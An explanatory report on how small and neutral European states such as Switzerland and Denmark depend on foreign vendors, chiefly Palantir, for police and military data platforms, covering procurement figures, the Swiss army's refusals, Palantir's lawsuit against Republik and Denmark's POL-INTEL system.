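# Small and neutral states that depend on foreign vendors for security-critical AI

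## What does a small state buy when it buys security AI from abroad?

Security-critical AI is AI software that an army, police force or intelligence service relies on for its core work, such as tracing a suspect, following units on a map or sorting intercepted messages. Small states buy most of theirs from foreign companies, especially American ones. The vendor, the company that supplies and maintains a system, must obey its home government, usually that of the country where it is headquartered. A Danish detective or a Lithuanian staff officer may therefore depend every day on a product that a company abroad can change and a foreign legislature can regulate.

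Palantir Technologies, an American company founded in 2003, is the vendor at the centre of most European disputes. One of its long-serving employees, interviewed in Software Engineering Daily's *SED1777 Palantir* (2024), traced its origin to counter-terrorism work after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first task was to solve what he called "the fragmented data problem", in which analysts and soldiers had to make decisions from scattered information. Palantir's main products, Gotham for security agencies and Foundry for a wider market, are data-integration platforms, which join separate databases so that users can search, link and analyse them in one place.

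### From a phone number to a decision

Suppose a police analyst is working on a smuggling case, and the only lead is a phone number from a suspect's handset. Three records are relevant. A telephone company's subscriber list gives a name for the number. The border police's log shows a man with that name driving a van into the country at two in the morning. A patrol's report, typed as free text eight months earlier, mentions a van with the same number plate outside a warehouse. Without a platform, the analyst has to query three systems separately and compare the results by hand, and has no particular reason to look for the patrol report.

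To set up a platform, engineers first write a connector for each of these source databases, which either copies the records or reads them in place. This work is slow because the databases record the same information differently. For example, one may store phone numbers with the country code and another without it, and clerks may have spelled the same surname in several ways.

The engineers then map the customer's data into an ontology, a model of people, places, events and links. A row in the subscriber list becomes a link between a person and a phone, and a line in the border log becomes an event with a time, a place, a traveller and a vehicle. The software also has to compare birth dates, addresses and document numbers to determine whether a man in the subscriber list and a man in the border log are the same person. It can mistakenly merge two strangers into one suspect or record one suspect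 as two people.

The analyst can now search the data as a network. Link analysis leads from the phone number to the man, from the man to the van and from the van to the warehouse, in three steps. If every point had 50 links, one step would reach 50 points, two steps up to 2,500 and three steps up to 125,000. Most of the people a wide search turns up have nothing to do with the case, so analysts narrow the search by date, place or type of link.

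Newer platforms add an assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The analyst types a question in ordinary words, and the model turns it into a database query and then drafts a summary of the results. This saves time, but the query may not match the question, or the summary may include a link that the records do not support, so a careful analyst checks the original records. A person then decides whether to ask a judge for a warrant, stop the van at its next crossing or drop the lead, and the platform stores the decision as another record.

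Sources disagree about how much of this is advanced technology. Lonsdale, in *Why we built Palantir*, a co-founder's account, describes a flexible platform for complex decisions, which engineers adapt to each customer and which should "augment, not replace" human beings. Kayser-Bril, in *Palantir, the secretive data behemoth linked to the Trump administration*, called the software nothing special, just a visual interface to the client's own data, built on existing tools. His article for the research group AlgorithmWatch was written when Palantir had never made a profit, so it is no guide to the present product. But it does identify where much of the value lies. A platform is worth little until someone has connected the customer's own databases, and no vendor can supply that work ready-made.

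### Three kinds of purchase

Platforms for police and intelligence work, like the one in the example, hold data about a country's residents and grow with each database the agency adds. *Palantir, going beyond the nation state?*, by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, lists the Norwegian, Danish and Dutch police among forces that have had contracts with Palantir. An agency can also buy only part of a product. According to Euronews (2026), some police forces in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Palantir's Gotham to investigate serious threats such as terrorist attacks.

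Military command software applies the same method to satellite pictures, drone video, the positions of units, and stocks of fuel and ammunition. Staff officers use it to follow a battle, choose targets and pass on orders, often within minutes, and it has to exchange data with allies' systems. The British Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), the official notice of a contract award, gives an example of what an army buys. The contract covers "continued licencing and support" for data analysis at several levels of secrecy, for work ranging from strategy to live operations, and the software must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The ministry is paying for permission to use the software and for help in using it, and both end with the contract. Because NATO uses Maven, a Palantir command system, an ally that also buys from Palantir has less work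 to do in connecting its own system.

A small state can also rent general-purpose large language models from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which run them in their own data centres. A ministry sends in text, gets text back and pays by volume. An intelligence service might use such a model to translate foreign newspapers, summarise long reports or write computer code. An office has no ontology to build and almost nothing to install, so it can start within a day, on a budget too small to attract parliament's attention. Ordinarily, though, every question goes to the provider's machines. An agency with the hardware and staff can avoid this by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run without its maker.

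In practice, the categories overlap. The assistant in a police platform often uses another company's language model, so the police force may rely on a firm with which it has no contract.

### Who does the work after the sale

Installing the software is a small part of the work. Someone must then write the connectors, build the ontology, design the screens, train the users and fix whatever breaks when a source database changes format. Palantir sends its own engineers to the customer to do much of this. *The Palantirization of everything* (Andrusko, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls them "forward-deployed engineers" and credits Palantir with pioneering the approach in the early 2010s.

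For many agencies, the vendor's engineers may be the main attraction. berthub.eu's *Some notes on how we ended up with Palantir*, an essay by a software entrepreneur, argues that police forces have for decades declined to invest in their own technical staff. They employ system administrators for routine office IT, but hardly anyone who could help with an investigation. Palantir's engineers fill that gap, and the licence fee reportedly covers them, so a department that could never get approval for expensive consultants can get them by buying software. The essay presents the pricing as hearsay, but it is consistent with the British award notice, which puts licences and support into a single agreement.

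The buyer must next settle where the software will run. It may run in the vendor's cloud, where the vendor maintains the computers, applies updates and can see when something fails. In an on-premises deployment, it runs on the customer's own machines. The strictest form is an air-gapped system, which has no outside network connection, so someone has to carry in each update on a disk. More isolation means more work for the customer's staff, which is a problem for an agency that bought the product because it was short of staff. Even an isolated system depends on the vendor for updates that correct security flaws, adapt the software to new operating systems and swap in newer AI models. The customer normally has no right to make these changes itself.

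Some military customers find the presence of vendor staff hardest to accept. In *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*, Biselli and Kurz (2026) mention a documentary film according to which the police in Hesse keep desks for Palantir employees. They also cite Thomas Daum, the vice-admiral in charge of Germany's cyber defence, who observed that company staff operate and maintain Maven at NATO. Daum told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that he could not imagine letting industry employees access the national database. Palantir replied to the journalists that technological sovereignty should be judged by who controls the data, the decisions and the mission, and not merely by the software supplier's nationality.

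Daum and Palantir are talking about somewhat different things. A state can have full legal control of its data while a vendor's employee operates the system that holds it. How much that matters depends on details that agencies seldom publish, and berthub.eu suggests asking how many vendor employees work on site, whether anybody supervises them when they open sensitive records, and whether the customer's own government has vetted them or simply trusts an American clearance.

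### Small states, neutral states and their reasons for buying abroad

Scholars have no agreed definition of a small state, and population thresholds differ between studies. For security AI, market size matters more than population. Here, a small state is one whose army and police are too small to bear the cost of a leading system alone, and whose order a large vendor could lose without much harm. Switzerland, Denmark, Norway, Lithuania and Serbia all fit. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is at the upper edge. It has more engineers and larger budgets, but it is still a modest customer for an American vendor.

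A neutral state has a policy of permanent neutrality, which commits it to take no part in wars between other states and to join no military alliance. Switzerland and Austria are the familiar European examples, and Serbia's parliament declared the country militarily neutral in 2007. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Lithuania are small but not neutral. They belong to NATO, so the United States is their ally as well as their vendor's home country.

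Israel shows why population is a poor measure. It has about ten million inhabitants, but conscription brings many of its best young programmers into military intelligence. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a company profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, cites a source saying that Israeli military intelligence tried Gotham in 2014 and then chose an internal system. According to the same source, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, has used Gotham for nearly a decade. So even a country with plenty of specialists bought the product for one agency while building its own for another.

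Most small states have no such supply of people. Governments rarely pay engineers anything near the market rate, according to berthub.eu, and rarely offer them a workplace where they feel valued. Departures also hurt a small state more than a large one, because two resignations may remove most of its knowledge of a system. And a platform costs nearly as much to develop for three thousand officers as for a hundred thousand, so a small state's cost per officer is much higher.

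Urgency is another reason to buy abroad. France's secret services and the Danish police became Palantir customers in 2016, after terrorist attacks in both countries, as Kayser-Bril recounts. A minister in that position wants something that works within months, so a finished foreign product is more attractive than a plan for a domestic one. Haste can also cut short the search for other suppliers. The police in Hesse bypassed the standard tender procedure and presented Palantir's tool as unavoidable, although rivals existed. The co-founder of Siren, an Irish company, claimed in 2017 to have won over former Palantir clients, mostly on price, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

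Buyers may also think the product is good. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders in August 2026 that Europe would have "rampant terrorism" without it, but he has an interest in selling it and gave no figures. Daum is a stronger source because he turned the company down and, in the same statement, as quoted by Euronews, said that the German military was interested in having the software's functions for its own database.

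### What the October 2026 survey counted

Until recently, nobody outside Palantir knew clearly how many European governments use it. In October 2026 a group of news organisations led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money published the first broad survey. VSquare's *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir* (2026) describes the method. Journalists from 18 countries, including Israel, searched public sources, questioned governments and in some cases filed freedom of information requests. In the Spanish newspaper *El País*, Grasso's *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (2026) mentions dozens of public documents on national and regional contracts.

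The journalists found national contracts for Palantir's software in at least 11 European countries. The armed forces use the software in eight of them and the national police in five. The contracts total at least €1.4 billion, which *11 europæiske lande har købt omstridt amerikansk software for 10,5 mia. kr* (Hagemann-Nielsen, 2026) gives as 10.5 billion Danish kroner. Palantir has offices in 14 European countries.

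Most of that money is British. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, calculated that the British state had spent or agreed to spend just over £992 million with Palantir since 2014, which is nearly €1.2 billion at the exchange rate Biselli and Kurz use. If the survey counted Britain in the same way, little more than €200 million remains for the other ten countries combined, including Spain, which is not a small state.

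The calculation is rough because the government has not yet paid about £372 million of the British sum, which depends on a defence contract and a health contract running to their full value. If the survey left that amount out, the other ten countries would account for some €650 million. It seems more likely that the survey included it, since Biselli and Kurz list the unpaid defence contract among the British orders.

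On either reading, a small state is a tiny customer for Palantir. The company expects more than $8 billion in revenue this year, according to Grasso, or about $22 million a day. The average for the ten countries outside Britain, over all the years the survey covers, equals between one and four days of that revenue. Karp said of the company's performance in Europe, "The growth sucks." A customer that small cannot expect to gain much leverage by threatening to leave.

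Not all of the €1.4 billion is security spending. Health contracts make up about £401 million of the British total if the health service's data platform runs its full course. The Ministry of Defence accounts for about £437 million, made up of £196 million in spending from April 2021 to 2026 and a new three-year contract worth £240.6 million. Colbert's figures include only £7.8 million for British police forces. Low spending doesn't necessarily mean low dependence, because a police force can come to rely on a system that costs very little compared with a hospital platform.

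The survey's totals are minimums. Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026) note in *‘A new kind of power’* that Palantir does not disclose who its European clients are, what they buy or how far they depend on it. Karp boasted of supporting "clandestine institutions" in Europe, and intelligence services do not normally publish their contracts. A country missing from the list of 11 may therefore have a contract that journalists could not find. The headline count also covers only national bodies, which excludes Germany's state police forces. Software that an army receives as part of another company's system would be easy to miss too.

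The total also reflects past decisions, and some customers have since changed course. Spain is letting its only contract lapse, Denmark abandoned a large purchase after advanced talks, and the Swiss military had already refused the software several times.

### Vendors other than Palantir

Palantir attracts much of the attention, but other companies also sell security AI abroad. *The global reckoning over Palantir and Cellebrite* (Weisenberger, 2026), a comment piece from Australia, discusses it alongside Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools let police extract data from locked phones. Such a tool could have produced the phone number in the smuggling case above. Chinese companies are strong in cameras and the software that analyses their pictures. Huawei supplied Belgrade's surveillance network, and Hikvision and Dahua sell cameras worldwide. i2 Analyst's Notebook, a link-analysis program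 that many police forces use, has belonged to a Canadian group since 2022. In June 2026, France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that his country would develop its own systems with a French company, ChapsVision, instead of continuing with Palantir.

One investigation can use several of these products. An Israeli tool unlocks the phone, a Chinese camera reads the van's number plate, an American platform connects the two, and a language model in a second American company's cloud writes the summary. A police force that replaced only the platform would still depend on three foreign vendors and the governments of their home countries.

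## Why did the Swiss army turn Palantir down?

The Swiss army has considered Palantir's software several times since 2018 and has never bought it. The best-documented reasons come from a December 2024 staff report. Its reviewers admired the software but advised against it, mainly because they feared Switzerland would lose control of its data. Other Swiss authorities also turned Palantir down, mostly for reasons that had little to do with security.

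### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about the Swiss case comes from the Zurich online magazine Republik and WAV, a non-profit collective of investigative journalists. For *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), the journalists filed 59 requests under the Swiss freedom of information law. They asked 41 federal offices for everything that a search for "Palantir" turned up in Acta Nova, the administration's internal records system. Most offices complied, and the searches produced dozens of hits. They also spoke to insiders and obtained a copy of the army's report.

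The record is incomplete because officials blacked out many passages and four bodies refused access: the cybersecurity office, the federal IT office, the procurement and buildings office and the general secretariat of the finance ministry. The search would also have missed any conversation that nobody entered in Acta Nova. Still, every department and office the journalists asked denied doing business with Palantir, and every Swiss police force denied using its software.

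### Seven years of offers

The first recorded meeting was on 23 April 2018, when the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, and a Swiss delegation visited Palantir's headquarters in Silicon Valley and met Shyam Sankar, then the company's chief operating officer. The delegation's note mentions a product presentation and a question about whether that year's Facebook data scandal might lead to regulation of Palantir too. The finance ministry refused to release the minutes. Two insiders say Palantir also met the army several times from 2018 onwards, without any concrete result.

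In January 2020 Karp and a Palantir vice-president, Laura Rudas, met the federal chancellor, Walter Thurnherr, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. On 15 March, the day before the government declared an "extraordinary situation" over Covid-19, Palantir wrote to Thurnherr to recommend Foundry for fighting the pandemic. Three days later it offered to help free of charge. Thurnherr received Rudas in Bern in May, and they discussed contact tracing. Because this was not his responsibility, he referred her to the Federal Office of Public Health.

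Nine months later Palantir submitted an offer to that office for software to monitor the vaccination campaign. The office chose a competitor, partly because its communications staff thought working with Palantir was too delicate. Its head of digitalisation sent an email apologising that the company had dropped out at such short notice "without ever really having been in".

Palantir approached other civilian offices at the same time. The Federal Statistical Office never answered a letter the company sent in June 2020, possibly because it was short of staff. The federal IT office spoke with Palantir three times in 2020 and 2021 and saw no need for its products. In October 2022 Palantir presented anti-money-laundering software at a workshop with the government's Money Laundering Reporting Office. That office concluded that using the software would probably be illegal, because no Swiss law provided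 for its use or for the data exchange with financial firms that it involved.

Palantir got further with the defence ministry. In 2020 armasuisse, the federal armaments office, asked it for an offer for the IT system of the army's intelligence service. Palantir's offer did not meet a mandatory requirement, so armasuisse turned it down. The office will not disclose which requirement. It may have concerned data protection, but it may equally have been a technical interface or a delivery date, so the refusal is weak evidence about security.

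Palantir next approached Thomas Süssli, then chief of the army. Louis Mosley, the company's head of European business, spoke to him in June 2024 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. According to an internal note, they talked about the army's interest in applying algorithms or AI to its data. Mosley proposed a live demonstration and recommended an application that measures the availability of military units. Such a tool would need records of soldiers, vehicles and supplies, and anyone who could read them would know how much of the army was ready to fight. The army staff then commissioned a report on whether the army could use Palantir's tools, and Süssli received it in early December.

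### What the staff report found

Fichter and colleagues give the fullest public account of the report, which is about 20 pages long. The reviewers called the software's performance "impressive", but they objected to the consequences of using it.

They expected the army to become more dependent on an American supplier and saw a risk that Switzerland would lose control of its data and some of its sovereignty. An army can replace a boot supplier within months, but if it loses the system its officers use to keep and search their intelligence, it may be unable to work normally until it has a replacement.

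In the most quoted passage, the reviewers wrote that the American government and its intelligence services might be able to look at sensitive data because Palantir has its headquarters in the United States. The passages that Republik published give no example of this happening. In their introduction, the journalists put the point more strongly, as a fear that Palantir would pass the army's confidential data to the CIA and the NSA. The reviewers' sentence covers both the possibility that Palantir would hand over data willingly and the possibility that the government would compel it to do so under American law.

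The defence ministry told Republik that the wording reflected a "precautionary weighing of risks". Palantir says its software makes an outflow of data technically impossible. This doesn't fully answer the reviewers, whose worry began with the country where Palantir is based. An air-gapped installation would make remote access very difficult for an American agency, but a Palantir engineer who came to repair it could still gain access. Fichter and colleagues do not mention which kind of installation the reviewers had in mind.

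The reviewers also found it unclear who would be able to access data the army shared with Palantir. This was an uncertainty rather than a flaw they had found in the product. A buyer can reduce such uncertainty by questioning the vendor, inspecting the system and writing access rules into the contract, but cannot eliminate it, because the vendor's engineers will always understand the software better than the customer does.

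Another objection would apply to a Swiss product as much as to an American one. The reviewers warned that collecting and analysing data on this scale could intrude on people's privacy, and they could not rule out that statistical correlations would bring certain people under suspicion by mistake. Link analysis software that ranks people by their connections may, for example, place a mechanic who repairs vans for three members of a smuggling ring above an actual smuggler who is careful with his phone.

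The reviewers concluded that the army should consider alternatives and do without Palantir. An army insider told Republik more bluntly that the political damage would far exceed the practical benefit and that better tools existed for assessing a military situation. His first argument is about reputation, so security was not the only consideration even inside the army.

Fichter and colleagues stress that the report came from a senior army body and that the ministry employs accomplished cryptologists. They do not say that any of those cryptologists examined the software, and nothing in their account suggests a technical test. The report is best read as a judgement about risk, and "precautionary" is a fair description of it. That judgement is still serious, because by the time an army has proof of a leak, the data is already lost.

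### Nine refusals or five?

There are two published counts of Swiss refusals. In December 2025 Fichter and colleagues counted at least nine immediate refusals by federal bodies, which cited a lack of need or the risk to their reputation. In October 2026 Republik and WAV published further findings as part of the European survey of Palantir's contracts. According to Swissinfo's summary of those findings, *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*, the army had considered working with the company five times and decided against it each time.

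The two figures appear to cover different parts of the state, so the second does not correct the first. Fichter and colleagues described the defence ministry separately from the nine, as the one place where Palantir made some progress, while the five all concern the army. Adding the figures to get fourteen could still count some refusals twice, because neither account lists them all. The 2024 report is presumably one of the army's five. The rejected offer of 2020 may be another, although armasuisse is a procurement office, and the meetings from 2018 onwards may account for the rest.

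The number of refusals also depends on what counts as one. Palantir made a written offer for the vaccination contract and lost to a competitor, which is clearly a refusal. Two other cases are less clear. The statistical office did not answer a letter, and Thurnherr sent Rudas to a different office.

Balz Oertli, one of the WAV journalists, told the Swiss public broadcaster that in three of the army's five cases, a lack of control over data had led to the rejection. "They obviously didn't trust Palantir enough," he said. No comparable security finding has emerged from the civilian offices. The health office feared for its reputation, which has no bearing on whether the software is safe. The IT office had no use for the software but could change its mind. The money-laundering office lacked a legal basis, which a new law could provide. Of these objections, only the one about control of data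 depends on who the vendor is and where it is headquartered.

Swiss companies have been less wary. The reinsurer Swiss Re, the drug maker Novartis and the media group Ringier all use Palantir to analyse their business data. A leak of their insurance or sales figures would not expose the country's defences.

### Palantir's suit against Republik

Palantir disputed the journalists' account of its Swiss campaign. In December 2025 it published a long "correction" in German on its blog, accusing them of false statements, as Kurz (2026) recounts in *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch*. It then asked Republik to print its replies to the articles of 8 and 9 December. The magazine refused, and on 19 January 2026 Palantir and its Swiss subsidiary asked the commercial court in Zurich to order it to print 23 counterstatements.

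Palantir based its lawsuit on a rule in the Swiss Civil Code that gives people and companies a right of reply to factual statements about them in the media. It did not allege defamation or seek damages, as the Financial Times noted in *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The right covers only statements that evidence could prove or disprove, not opinions. The statement must also directly affect the claimant, for instance by harming its reputation. The reply must be short and answer the statement with facts. A publisher may refuse a reply that is obviously untrue, but serious doubts about its truth are not enough.

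The Zurich commercial court (Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich) dismissed 22 of the 23 requests in its *Urteil vom 4. Juni 2026*. Many failed because they disputed opinions. The judges held, for example, that calling Palantir's efforts persistent and a "large sales campaign" was the journalists' assessment. Other proposed replies answered claims that Republik had not made. Palantir wanted to state that it had never bid for the army intelligence system in a formal tender. The judges found that the article did not clearly claim it had, and that taking part in a tender would not harm a company's reputation. Palantir did not deny that it had made an offer and that nothing came of it.

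The request that succeeded concerned the history of Foundry. Republik had written that Palantir originally developed it for American counter-insurgency operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir wanted to reply that Foundry began as a general-purpose product for commercial customers in industries such as energy, transport and health. To show that this was obviously false, Republik submitted company material with the phrase "battle-tested" and a video screenshot in which only a subtitle was legible. The judges reasoned that software could have been tested in battle without having been designed for it. They also found the statement in a company presentation that Foundry "originated in counter-terrorism and defence" too vague to settle the matter. Republik had to print the reply, although the judges wrote that the product's origin remained unclear.

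A court order to print a reply therefore does not mean that the reply is true, and the dismissal of the other requests does not mean that Republik's reporting is accurate in general. Kurz goes somewhat too far in writing that the judgment shows the magazine's account of the seven-year campaign to be factual. Palantir merely did not contest the basic facts, namely that it had tried to win federal authorities as customers and that no cooperation had come about in seven years.

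The same holds for the army report, where the concession is more valuable. According to the Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich, Palantir disputed neither the individual criticisms that Republik had reported nor the reviewers' conclusion. This is good evidence that the magazine summarised the report faithfully, because no one had more reason to object than Palantir. But the judges had no cause to examine whether American agencies could read Swiss data through the software, so the ruling does not address that question.

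It also leaves open some points that would affect how much weight the report carries. Palantir's proposed reply touched on whether the reviewers had assessed a specific offer or carried out a technical or security assessment, and whether anyone had contacted the company. The judges rejected this text because it added information that the article had given no occasion for. They did observe that Republik had made clear to its readers that the army staff was considering in general whether to use Palantir's tools and had no concrete offer before it. Strictly speaking, then, the army's advisers recommended in December 2024 that it not pursue a purchase.

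Palantir had to pay 95 per cent of the court's 9,000-franc fee and give Republik 9,900 francs for legal expenses. The company welcomed the ruling as confirmation of its right to a counterstatement, and by the end of June it had decided not to appeal, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026). The Financial Times observed that the suit had drawn wider attention to the documents it concerned.

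### A refusal without a ban

These decisions do not prevent the army from buying Palantir's software next year. The defence ministry, under Martin Pfister, has not ruled out the company in principle, and Palantir can still make new offers. A future chief of the army could commission another report and reach a different conclusion, particularly if the alternatives proved disappointing.

The Green Party has submitted a parliamentary initiative to ban contracts with foreign providers of such services, citing the same concerns about transparency and confidential data that the army's experts had raised. Parliament had not yet debated the proposal when Swissinfo reported on it on 19 October 2026. A ban could not take effect quickly, because parliament would have to draft the law itself, and committees of both chambers must normally agree before drafting starts.

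As Swissinfo describes it, the proposal would ban foreign providers. Taken literally, that would exclude French and German companies as well as American ones, and the army would have to get alternatives from Swiss suppliers or build them itself.

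## How did Denmark come to use Palantir in policing and turn from it in defence?

The Danish police bought Palantir's Gotham in 2016 and still use it, under the name POL-INTEL, to search across their databases. The Danish armed forces tested Palantir's software in 2025 but did not buy it. Between the two decisions, US President Donald Trump began demanding control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish realm.

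### How the police chose Palantir

*The Digital Leviathan* (Karlsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, gives the fullest account of the police purchase. It draws on internal police documents and on interviews with officials, officers and a Palantir manager. Karlsson criticises data-driven policing and tried to provoke public debate about POL-INTEL, but much of his evidence comes from people who wanted the platform.

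Karlsson begins with the failure of POLSAG, a case-handling system that the Danish police started trying to introduce in 2005 to replace POLSAS, which dated from the 1980s. POLSAG ran only on the small island of Bornholm, and the state abandoned it in early 2012 at a cost of 567 million Danish kroner, about €76 million. The state's auditors blamed poor management by the police. Several people told Karlsson that the failure was a major reason the police looked for a finished product that another force already used.

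In September 2014 a Danish police delegation travelled to the United States to see two candidate systems, Palantir's, used by the Los Angeles police, and IBM's, used by the Boston police. The delegation reported that Palantir had a working product that would meet Danish needs, and that IBM could not show a standard product in real police use. It is unclear why the police looked at only these two vendors. Politicians were reluctant to pay for more police IT after POLSAG.

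In February 2015, a gunman in Copenhagen killed one person at a cultural centre and another at a synagogue. Five days later the government announced twelve measures against terrorism. One provided 150 million kroner for IT and analysis, including a platform that the police would share with PET, the Danish Security and Intelligence Service. A former senior official in the justice ministry told Karlsson that the attacks were probably "a way to sort of put this on the agenda". A police director also told a student interviewer that the police already had a system in mind and needed to find 25 million kroner for it. The attacks therefore explain the funding better than the choice of vendor.

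The police opened a tender in December 2015 for an existing commercial product. Seventeen companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Motorola, came to the first meeting. According to Palantir's Scandinavian manager, every competitor had dropped out by the end because they would have had to build what Palantir could already install. Karlsson argues that the specifications fitted Gotham so closely that they shut out most other bidders in practice, though he does not allege corruption. Both explanations can be true, because a buyer that has just lost a lot of money on a development project has good reason to insist on a finished product, and this requirement favours any company that already has one.

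### A law written around the product

Palantir won the contract in mid-2016, before Danish law clearly allowed the police to use such a platform. Denmark changed the law to close this gap, whereas the Swiss money-laundering office later treated a similar one as a reason to refuse Palantir's software.

The police themselves wrote the first draft of the executive order, the ministerial regulation that contains the detailed rules. The former ministry official called this "a bit unusual". The police's former data protection officer, who drafted the order, told Karlsson that he would ask Palantir whether it could build a certain function. If the company said no and suggested something else, he put the suggestion into the rules. This was a practical way to avoid requiring functions that Palantir could not build, but it also meant that Palantir's product helped to shape the rules that were supposed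 to control its use. A rival's product might fit those rules less well.

The new section 2a of the Police Act lets the police carry out "cross-cutting information analyses" whenever their duties require it, and collect information from publicly available sources. It leaves the permitted purposes, the deletion deadlines and the technical safeguards to the justice minister. The ministry consulted more than 50 organisations. Nineteen replied, ten of them to say they had no comments. The Danish Institute for Human Rights asked whether analysis on this scale would lead to general surveillance of everyone in the country. Some members of parliament raised similar concerns at the first reading in April 2017. At the second reading, on 30 May, nobody asked to speak, and the bill went straight to its final reading.

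Karlsson reports objections from the consultation and from parliament about what the Danish police might do to people in Denmark. In October 2016, the newspaper *Information* had pointed out that the CIA's venture fund had helped to finance Palantir and that Peter Thiel, the company's largest shareholder, supported Donald Trump, but its main worry was also mass surveillance of Danes. Hardly anyone seems to have asked what would happen if Denmark and the United States fell out.

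### What POL-INTEL contains and who uses it

POL-INTEL joins 11 databases. Four are the police's own: the POLSAS case files, the criminal register, an investigation database and the register of weapons permits. Three cover the general population and record the address and photograph of every resident and the past and present owners of every vehicle. Interpol's system and the Schengen Information System add data from abroad. The remaining two hold reports of suspected money laundering and records of air passengers. Officers can also add material by hand, such as newspaper articles or Facebook data.

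The police use two versions of POL-INTEL. POL-INTEL Finder, which had about 10,000 users in 2021, is a search box that the police and Palantir compare to Google. POL-INTEL Analyse had about 650 users that year, mostly intelligence staff and managers, and offers maps, charts and link analysis. A search for a man places him at the centre of a diagram, with lines to his cars, address, relatives and the cases in which he was a suspect or a witness. The force has around 17,000 employees, so more than half probably have access.

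Officers can still open the underlying databases directly, as they did before 2018. If Palantir's software stopped working, the police would lose the joint search and the analysts' tools but keep those databases.

The police paid Palantir 211.3 million kroner (about €28 million) between 2016 and 2025, according to figures that the business daily Børsen obtained and Computerworld's *Rigspolitiet kobler Grønlands Politi på Palantir* (2026) repeated. That is about 2,100 kroner (€280) a year for each Finder user. The total is less than half of what the state lost on POLSAG, but it covers only Palantir's bills, not the work of the police's own staff.

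### What researchers found

Before the launch, a police director called POL-INTEL a "super weapon" and "a quantum leap into a modern police". He expected it to reverse how the police divided their time, which was 80 per cent collecting data and 20 per cent processing it.

The platform's launch slipped from late 2017 to early 2018 because some of the old databases were hard to connect. The first arrests that the police credited to it were made in a rape case in Helsingør and a pickpocketing case at Aarhus railway station. In November 2019 an internal review found that several of the planned benefits had not appeared or had fallen short, and attributed this largely to users and the organisation still adapting. When Karlsson submitted his thesis in December 2024, the police had still not connected the number-plate cameras or the system for telephone data, both of which they had planned to include.

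The police's telecommunications centre converted telephone data using software with a home-made timer, which sometimes sent files to investigators before the conversion had finished. A first estimate was that this could have affected 10,000 criminal cases, but later checks reduced the number substantially. The fault was outside POL-INTEL and would also have affected a system without foreign vendors.

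The police also gave up their plan to predict crime. In 2018 the same director explained that Denmark has too little crime for software to calculate where the next burglary will happen. Karlsson thinks that prediction survives in looser forms. Analysts use POL-INTEL to map where crime concentrates, and managers send patrols there. The patrols stop people and file reports in POLSAS, POL-INTEL copies the reports, and the next map shows even more activity in the same place. If officers already stop members of ethnic minorities more often, managers who follow the map will keep sending patrols back to where those stops happened. Any vendor's platform would have this weakness, because it starts with the records that officers enter.

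In *A world of Palantir*, Galis and Karlsson (2024) call the ontology of Palantir's platform "inherently political", drawing on interviews about it with Palantir engineers and police users. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether two men once stopped in the same car count as associates, and that decision affects whom an analyst sees as suspicious. In their account, the ontology brings ideological and economic choices into Danish policing and changes which skills belong to the officer and which to the machine. In *Scientification through privatization* (2025), they warn that decisions and knowledge in criminal justice are passing to private companies without public values. This dependence is subtler than the need for updates, because a police force can own its data and servers and still think in categories it worked out with a vendor.

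### The extension to Greenland

Greenland has its own police district under the Danish National Police. *Afsløring* (Sommer and Hagemann-Nielsen, 2026), published in Børsen on 11 June 2026, used justice ministry documents released under access-to-information rules to report that the National Police had fully connected the Greenland police to POL-INTEL in November 2025. American threats to take over Greenland were already familiar by that November and had not stopped when the article appeared. A week before publication, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had told a House of Representatives hearing that Greenland was part of Denmark "for now".

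Jacob Kaarsbo, a former analyst at the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, called the decision to introduce Palantir in Greenland "tone-deaf". *Amerikansk selskab har fået adgang til Grønlands Politi* (Panduro, 2026) quotes him as saying that Denmark should not have done so at this moment because it created "a new security risk". Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected to public authorities still rolling out systems from controversial American vendors with deep roots in American intelligence. Karlsson was puzzled because he had the impression that the Danish state and police, whatever they said in public, had been moving away from Palantir and looking for other solutions.

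The National Police replied that Danish police control the data in POL-INTEL, that the servers are on police premises in Denmark, and that all processing takes place on the police's internal network. Computerworld added that neither the police nor the justice ministry had answered Børsen's follow-up questions. The justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, declined to comment.

Palantir's response in July was not specific to Greenland. Sommer (2026) reported in *Dansk Palantir-chef* that Nikolaj Gammeltoft, a Dane who works in the company's executive office, called the accusations against it "false and actually ridiculous". By then the company was campaigning against what it called myths and nonsense about its work in Europe.

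Some of the coverage went beyond the evidence. The Greenland police are known to have gained access to a platform built on Palantir's software, but the headlines described Palantir as gaining access to the Greenland police. Panduro wrote that Thiel and parts of the American intelligence community could "therefore" obtain highly secret information about Greenland, which does not follow from who made the software. If the servers are where the police say they are, an American agency would still need a way to get into them.

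But the police's reply does not rule out access through updates or maintenance staff. A leak would also matter more in Greenland than in a Danish suburb, because Greenland's police would record threats against local politicians, investigate foreign influence campaigns and keep order at protests against a takeover. Kaarsbo's argument rests on the judgement that this was a bad time to add such material to an American product, and it does not require proof of a leak. The police have not publicly explained what Greenland gained that could not wait.

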